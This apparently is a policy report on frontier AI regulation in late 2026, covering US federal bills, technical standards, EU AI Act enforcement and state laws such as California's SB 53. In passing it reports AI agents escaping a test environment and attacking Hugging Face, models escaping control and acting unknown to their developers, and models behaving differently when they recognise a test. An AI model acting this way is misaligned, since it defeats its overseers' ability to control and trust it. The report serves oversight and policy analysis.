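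The formula also favours reviewing models selectively. Suppose an ordinary new model has a 0.02 percent chance of causing the disaster, and a model known to be able to break into networks has a 2 percent chance. Reviewing the ordinary model saves $0.1 billion and costs $0.8 billion, while reviewing the dangerous one saves $10 billion. This is a reason to require developers to report dangerous findings, which would then lead to a review, rather than to require a licence for every frontier model. As with a capability threshold, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, so somebody else has to run tests too.

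The formula leaves out a good deal. It treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion, although most people would pay extra to avoid a disaster from which a country might not recover. It also doesn't distinguish between the developer and its customers, who bear the delay, and the victims of an attack, who may never have used the model. A rival, perhaps in another country, might release a similar model a month later, in which case the review prevents less harm than it seems to. But regulators also learn from each review, which makes the next one quicker and more accurate.

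### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had several competing proposals, which differ most in who could stop a model and when.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of similar size, from three listed causes |
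| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Barred by law until the developer joins federal testing | Before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Barred by law | If the model counts as superintelligence |

Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, has a graduate degree in AI and made a fortune in video games. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) thinks he combines his knowledge of the technology with his party's dislike of intervening in business. Supporters of the bill also want one national standard, which Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter, contrasts with a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office. The bill would displace the frontier safety laws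 of California, New York and Illinois, as the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office confirms. Gaining a national emergency power would therefore mean losing some state rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft that preceded the bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it harmful overall because of its sweeping effect on state laws.

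Trahan, a Democrat, is now rewriting the bill, H.R. 9925. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would override state laws only where they are weaker, widen incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. None of these reported changes concerns the emergency order. Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She needs him less than she did in July, because Democrats won both chambers in November. But the current bill lapses when the new Congress begins in January, and a Republican president could veto a new version.

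Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would require safety frameworks, model reports and regular outside evaluation. It differs from the FRONTIER Act on the power to halt a model. The Commerce Department could do so only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In the example, an evaluator who took the full 72 hours to report the danger would leave the department four days to prepare its case and get a ruling. No other federal body could halt the model's development, release or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

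A judge would protect developers from a hasty or vindictive official, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection after the suspension in June. Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Yeni Şafak reported that he also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state law, but that would not answer the complaint about the judge. A law could address much of that complaint by letting the Secretary act at once and requiring a court to review the order within days.

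Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, rely on testing instead. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as introduced in September 2025, would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release an advanced model unless they take part. Developers that took part could still release a model that did badly. Officials would know about the cyber capability in the example but would need another law to act on it. Hawley also has a bill with Senator Chris Murphy that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers, according to Crowell & Moring.

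OpenAI has proposed principles instead of a bill. It published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, a day after the White House issued its executive order and in the same week that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In September, seven weeks after admitting its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Such rules would put the burden on the models that matter most, including the one in the example. They would also make the developer's own tests decisive, unless the law gave outsiders the right to test the models too.

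## How do legal duties become technical standards?

A law can require a developer to manage severe risks without specifying how. Someone still has to decide which risks count as severe, which tests to run and what result is good enough. Engineers and companies settle many of those details by writing technical standards.

### Principles and rules

Legislators can write a broad principle, such as requiring frontier AI to be safe and secure, or a specific rule, such as requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Principles to Rules* that rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to change and suit a regulator that does not yet know exactly what behaviour it wants.

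Suppose a law had required OpenAI to run its July tests "in a secure environment". To prove a breach, a regulator would have needed experts to argue what "secure" meant for agents that capable, and OpenAI could have hired its own experts to dispute that definition. If the law had banned internet connections on test machines, an inspector could have checked them in an afternoon. But the ban would also have ruled out tests that are realistic only if the model can download software.

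Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. The law would probably become more specific over time. Their advice depends on seven assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but lack the incentive to put the public first, and that officials can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. If a government adopts the principles without the close oversight, developers judge their own compliance. A regulator with few experts may therefore do better with some crude rules. A few duties can already be precise, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, because officials can check a date without understanding the model.

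Principles also tend to lead to further documents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models spells out duties in the AI Act, but in October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on just one of the code's commitments, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The report includes a detailed checklist.

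### Who writes the standards

| Body | Who decides | Main document on AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC (international) | National standards bodies, one vote each | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in an organisation |
| CEN and CENELEC (European) | National standards bodies, with weighted votes | EN 18286, on quality management under the AI Act |
| NIST (US government) | Agency staff, after public comment | AI Risk Management Framework |
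| TC260 (China) | A state-supervised committee of officials, companies and researchers | Security requirements for generative AI services |
| Frontier Model Forum (industry) | Its members, which are large AI developers | Reports on testing and safety frameworks |

At ISO and IEC, national bodies send experts to a working group, which drafts a text and revises it until no important objection remains. The national bodies then comment and vote. The process commonly takes about three years. The experts' employers usually pay for their time, so a large company can afford to send more people than a charity or university can. The Frontier Model Forum can move faster because only its members have to agree, but nobody represents the public there.

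### What a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to set up a management system for AI. Its leaders must adopt a policy and assign responsibilities. Staff must assess the risks of the organisation's AI and its effects on people and society, choose controls to address them, and keep records. The organisation must also audit itself, review the results and correct any problems. An outside certifier can then check the system and issue a certificate.

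The NIST framework, published in January 2023, covers similar ground under four headings. "Govern" is about policies and responsibilities. "Map" is about the setting in which people use the AI and who could be harmed. "Measure" is about testing and tracking risks, and "manage" is about deciding what to do about them. The framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, and NIST does not issue certificates for it.

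An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a process and follows it. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a cautious developer and a reckless one could both pass. The certifier examines the organisation, not the abilities of each new model. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, and in 2026 it disclosed breaches during tests of its models. A good process makes a company more likely to notice and fix such problems, but it cannot show that a particular model is safe.

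China's standard, which TC260 issued in 2024, sets pass marks. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it ought to answer. An inspector can check these figures easily. But the questions largely concern content, including political content that the Chinese state forbids, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass.

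### Harmonised standards in Europe

Under EU law, the Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard for a legal requirement, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A product that meets this harmonised standard then has a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this means that the authorities must prove the product breaks the law, rather than the company having to prove that it complies.

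The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard describes the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI need, including requirements for governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). High-risk AI includes systems used in hiring and law enforcement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) says that a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The provider still has to show separately that its AI system is accurate and secure.

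The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and EN 18286 covers one of them. CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline in autumn 2025 (IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*). They then asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). As of early 2026, several standards were not due until April 2027 (CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*). In July, partly because the standards were late, the EU postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*).

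None of the ten areas covers frontier models as such. Companies can follow the code of practice for those models, but doing so does not give them the presumption of conformity.

Because these standards have legal force, it matters who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that the standards bodies run the drafting, which it called a private activity, and that seven of its officials follow the committee's work as non-voting observers. The Commission had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing whom the experts worked for, which makes the complaint hard to confirm or refute. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman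 asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission's main defence is that it checks each standard against the law before publishing the reference, and that the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. These safeguards should stop a standard that plainly falls short of the law, but they give less protection where the law is vague, because several quite different standards could satisfy it and the drafters choose among them. The Commission accepts that it cannot interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

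### From a statute to a hacking test

Private parties decide much of what a legal duty to assess a model's cyberattack capabilities requires in practice. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model will carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and how it takes account of national and international standards. But the Act sets no capability threshold, so the developer decides how capable of hacking its model can become before extra precautions apply.

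Developers looking for a standard could use NIST's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, revised in January 2025. It recommends that they anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, and deal with it before release. The guidance is voluntary and sets no threshold for compliance.

Companies therefore set the threshold in their own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's staff then had to decide which targets count as reasonably well defended and which test results would show that a model had reached that level. Those decisions affect the security of other people's networks, but the networks' owners had no part in them.

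Finally, someone tests the model. In a common type of test, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cybench, a public benchmark from 2024, has 40 such tasks taken from hacking competitions. Suppose a developer uses a 40-task test and decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it solves at least 20. The pass mark and the success rates in this example are invented.

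If the model has a 5 percent chance of solving each task in one attempt, it will solve about two of the 40, and the developer will treat it as safe. If the developer allows 20 independent attempts and counts any success, the chance for each task is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

The same model now solves about 26 tasks and needs the safeguards. Allowing twenty attempts may be the fairer test, because a real attacker can often try again, although each failure might alert the defenders. The developer chooses the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, all of which can matter more than the pass mark.

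Scores also vary by chance. A model with an even chance of succeeding at each task would score between 14 and 26 in about 19 tests out of 20, so a score of 18 is weak evidence that it is below the line. A regulator who sees only "passed" would not know the score or how weak the evidence is.

The developer also decides how securely to isolate the test, and OpenAI's isolation failed in July. Testers often need to reduce safeguards, because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. A useful standard for such tests would therefore have to cover isolation as well as the score.

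### Expertise, speed and national differences

Developers' staff know more than almost anyone about testing frontier models, and a committee without them would probably write poor standards. But their employers gain from standards that match their existing practices. Public money can help others take part. The EU's StandICT programme has given over €7 million in total to more than 900 experts, according to the Commission's FAQ. The average of roughly €7,800 each will not pay for years of committee work. Publishing committee members' affiliations would cost much less and would at least let outsiders see whether one interest dominates.

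Consensus takes time, especially in a large committee. About 200 people registered for the European AI committee's meeting in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). When CEN and CENELEC handed the late drafts to a small group, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, the law firm CMS reported. Their warning should be taken seriously, because a small group is likely to leave out the people with the least money. But the Commission first asked for these standards in 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as in the earlier example, it falls to a twenty-seventh in three years. A frontier standard that took as long to write could describe tests that were no longer very informative.

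Companies also need time to adapt once a standard exists. The German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to an investment firm, interviewed 23 European AI providers, including Mistral. *Making digital regulation work* reports that the two groups concluded the timetable was unrealistic for most organisations, especially small ones. Both groups have an interest in later deadlines, though the EU eventually extended the deadlines.

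A single international standard would let a developer test a model once and sell it everywhere, and would give small countries tests they could not afford to design. Existing agreements let CEN adopt ISO standards in full, but the Commission asked for a separate European standard on quality management because the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the AI Act. Countries will disagree even more about which political answers a chatbot may give. They have less reason to disagree about how to measure whether a model can break into a network, so they could use the same test and set different pass marks.

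### Standards for frontier models

By late 2026, the documents written specifically for frontier models were mostly voluntary guidance, such as NIST's draft on misuse and the Frontier Model Forum's reports, alongside the EU code. None of the standards described here sets a level of hacking or biological skill at which a frontier model becomes too dangerous to release.

Researchers do not yet know how to set such a level well, because test scores are still a poor guide to the damage a model could do in practice. Tests also become too easy as models improve, and leading models now solve almost all of Cybench. Measuring whether a model would deceive its developer is harder still, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Brundage and colleagues say that standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are only just emerging, and that the deepest audits,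 which could rule out serious deception by the company itself, are not yet feasible.

A standards body could still make progress by standardising how developers report test results before it sets a pass mark. Developers would state how many attempts they allowed, which tools the model had, how long it ran and how they isolated it. A regulator could then compare two companies' results, and after a few years would have better evidence for where to set the pass mark.

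## How does the European Union regulate the largest models?

The EU regulates frontier AI through the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce it only on 2 August 2026. By early December 2026, the Commission had held that power for four months.

### Two tiers of duties

The first tier covers every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires the company to write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 54 requires a company based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

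The second tier covers models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that could cause widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Under Article 51, a model enters this tier if it crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold or the Commission designates it.

Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and guard against attacks on the model and the computers that hold it.

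Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model reaches the compute threshold, or once the provider knows that it will. The provider can then argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission keeps a public list of the models in the systemic-risk tier, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

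### The code of practice

Article 55 is short, and a company could read "assess and reduce" in many ways. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is much more detailed. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, and its safety and security chapter is for the second tier.

Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Three working groups wrote the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Their chairs were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, for risk assessment; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, for technical safeguards; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, for governance. The vice-chairs included Marta Ziosi, who later led the Carnegie report on California's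 law, and Markus Anderljung, who was lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*. The chapter resembles the minimum standards that paper proposed in 2023.

A developer following the safety chapter first writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The developer then identifies the risks of each model. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others.

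Next, the developer analyses each risk, using tests of the model and other evidence of how harm could occur. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. The developer then compares the findings with the risk levels it set in its framework, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also protect the model's weights from theft, including by its own staff.

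The developer sets all this out in a report that the AI Office should receive by the time the model is released. After release, the developer monitors the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days to make a first report if the model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

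The code does not require anyone to approve a release. In the earlier example, the developer that discovers its model's hacking ability a week before launch would have to reassess the risk, but it could go ahead on Monday if it judged its safeguards sufficient. The AI Office might learn of the discovery that day, and might wait up to 15 business days for the full report if the developer sent an interim one at once. The office would check the decision against the developer's own limit for acceptable risk.

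### Who signed, and what the others must do

The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

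A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties. Under *Article 55*, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are good enough. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with those in the code and explain the differences, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. Meta therefore avoided some specific promises but has to persuade officials that its alternatives are as good.

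Signing the code has a few advantages. The Commission and the member states have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance, and under Article 101 the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. The Commission also said that, at the start, it would not necessarily treat a signatory as having broken its commitments if it needed time to carry them all out. However, signing also gives officials a detailed list of commitments to compare with the company's conduct if it later falls short.

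### Who does what

The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models across the EU. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software for hiring. Central enforcement puts the few people with the right expertise in one place and stops developers from choosing the country with the most lenient regulator.

Three other bodies have advisory roles. One is the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model. The Board held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026.

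The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge. Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the second tier. An alert can lead to an evaluation or a designation, though the Commission does not have to act on it. Alerts are a useful check because developers report their own compute, but the experts need some evidence to form a suspicion. They can ask the Commission to request information on their behalf.

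The Advisory Forum includes companies and campaign groups. It started late, and rights groups and academics protested in a letter (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*). At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the forum elected one co-chair from a digital rights group and one from a Portuguese AI company (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, and another for businesses that build on someone else's model. These channels may matter as much as the committees, since an employee can know about a hidden incident that no outside expert knows about.

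### From a question to a fine

The Commission usually begins by asking for documents and information under Article 91. It can send a simple request or a formal decision. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also begin with an evaluation when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The Commission may demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to everything the provider's own employees can see. It may also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch what the evaluators try.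 The Commission has to consider any contracts an expert had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months when deciding whom to appoint.

This is much better access than outside testers usually get under private contracts. Before August, the EU also depended on the companies' goodwill. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had approached the Commission about giving it access to a model, while cooperation with Anthropic was more difficult.

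Under Article 93 the Commission can then require the provider to comply with its duties. It can require new safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, or order the provider to withdraw or recall it. The provider may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the Commission needs a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. The American FRONTIER Act would set a much higher bar for harm but require no breach of the law, and its orders could cover a developer's internal use. The EU regulation mentions only blocking a model from the market, which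 would do little about a model that is dangerous inside the company.

Finally, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its annual turnover, about 11 days of sales, or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could therefore in principle be fined 15 percent of it, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

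A large developer may have more to fear from losing the EU market than from a fine. If the company with the €50 billion turnover earns a fifth of it in the EU, an order stopping all those sales would cost it €1.5 billion in revenue in about 55 days. European businesses that rely on the model would also have to find another one quickly, so officials may hesitate to use their strongest power against a model that many Europeans already use.

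### What the Commission has done so far

| Step | Article | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | August and November 2026 |
| Evaluation of a model | 92 | None announced |
| Corrective measures or market restriction | 93 | None announced |
| Fine | 101 | None |

The Commission first used its powers in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November that the Commission had asked the companies how they keep their models safe, use outside experts and monitor models after release. All the companies had answered, and the AI Office was studying the replies, Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações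 da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports.

The EU had probably not opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic when several outlets reported one in October. The requests they described covered the same subjects as the August requests, and Virkkunen mentioned no separate October round when she later recounted the sequence of events. She also said that investigations could still follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

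On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, this time about the summer's incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a Commission spokesperson cited by Uuk. The public record shows no formal step beyond these questions. When EU ministers discussed AI safety on 1 December, they talked mainly about a global agreement and cybersecurity.

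The Commission may also have to defend its right to act. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains. The main model in the July attack had never been on sale, and some lawyers think the Act does not cover it. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

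The lawyers have the more natural reading of the exemption, since OpenAI meant the test to be closed. However, it would be odd if a developer gained protection because its own isolation measures failed. The Commission can also point out that the duty to notify it of a powerful model can arise before release, and that both companies signed a code requiring them to assess and reduce risks before they put a model on the market. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If it sides with the lawyers, EU rules will have a serious gap in how they cover internal deployment.

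### Do the rules rely too much on the companies' word?

In November 2026 the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to the European Council, the body in which EU leaders meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including compute figures and test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and market bans where necessary.

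The complaint is accurate. A developer calculates the compute that determines its model's tier, sets its own risk levels, runs most of the tests and decides when an event counts as an incident. Virkkunen described external testing as an obligation under the Act, but Article 55 requires adversarial testing without saying who must do it. The firm requirement to use outside testers is in the voluntary code, which allows two exceptions.

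Defenders can point out that developers know their models best, and that the Commission can fine those who mislead it and examine any model in depth. This is a good answer to the worry that companies will lie about test results, provided the AI Office has the staff to repeat the tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was already facing criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Some governments share the concern. Finland and Estonia have called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and Hungary has proposed a team of evaluators with security clearance (Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*).

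Relying on companies to report incidents works less well when they don't know what happened. Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to Euronext. By November, Virkkunen was saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. To find out how often a model escaped last spring, officials need the company's logs and someone able to read them, because testing the model's weights won't show it. The Commission can ask for such records, but Articles 91 to 93 do not mention surprise inspections, which EU officials can carry out in competition cases.

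### Do they hold back European firms?

In July 2025 nearly 50 European chief executives asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act, including the rules for general-purpose models. They warned that unclear and overlapping regulations threatened Europe's competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. In autumn 2026 The54, a group of 59 entrepreneurs and scientists, published a letter calling for binding cuts to red tape. The signatories include the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and DeepL and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026).

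The Commission replies that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. This is convincing for the safety duties, which apply only to the few companies whose models reach the second tier. Much of the complaint also concerns matters other than the rules for general-purpose models. The54 asks for a single set of company rules across the EU, easier access to capital and a large AI budget. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained about disproportionate compliance costs under the rules for high-risk systems (*Joint Letter*). The EU has since postponed those rules but has not changed the timetable for general-purpose models.

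Mistral and several smaller European developers signed the code, but this is only weak evidence that the burden is light, because they would have had to meet the same legal duties without signing. The November letter goes further and argues that full enforcement would benefit European companies. Enforcement could do so if it prevents attacks on their networks, though nobody has measured that benefit against the cost of compliance.

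The burden could become significant for a European start-up that tries to reach the frontier. The EU has no revenue test like California's, so a laboratory with almost no sales would take on the same four duties as Google once its model crossed the threshold. It would have to pay for security against determined thieves, months of testing and outside evaluators before it had earned anything from the model. The EU could exempt such companies until they grow, but that would leave out models just as capable as those it regulates. Publicly funding their testing and security would cost taxpayers more but would keep those models regulated.

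## What is binding in the United States, and what is voluntary?

As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal statute written for frontier AI. A few states set the binding safety rules for frontier developers. The federal government relied on companies' promises and on older laws that apply to businesses in general.

### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws based on safety frameworks, disclosure and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal risk reporting.

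| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits begin in 2028 |

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a basic report with each new model, and none may make a materially false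 or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

As under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a developer's promises in its framework are enforceable, but it can change them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's list of incidents resembles the FRONTIER Act's, but theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if someone dies or is hurt, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face had no reported injuries and did little damage, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the test for deception.

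California's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, and one with $50 billion does so in about ten minutes.

The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million, which the state's attorney general can seek in court. She kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, so from January a developer covered by both laws will usually have three days to report one, rather than 15.

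Illinois adds a requirement for outside audits. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but does not require it to hire any. Until the Illinois audits begin, officials in the three states will depend mainly on what developers report about themselves and on whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California nearly enacted a much stricter law in 2024. SB 1047, which the legislature passed, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols and build in a way to shut a model down completely before training it. They would also have needed an outside audit every year and had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Given the bill's $100 million cost threshold, those maximums would have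 started at $10 million and $30 million.

Several of the largest developers fought the bill. Critics said the shutdown requirement was technically infeasible and would discourage open-source development, since a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it targeted all large models regardless of risk, according to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*. Newsom then asked a group of experts for an alternative, and their report, by Bommasani and colleagues, favoured transparency. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, drew on the report for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

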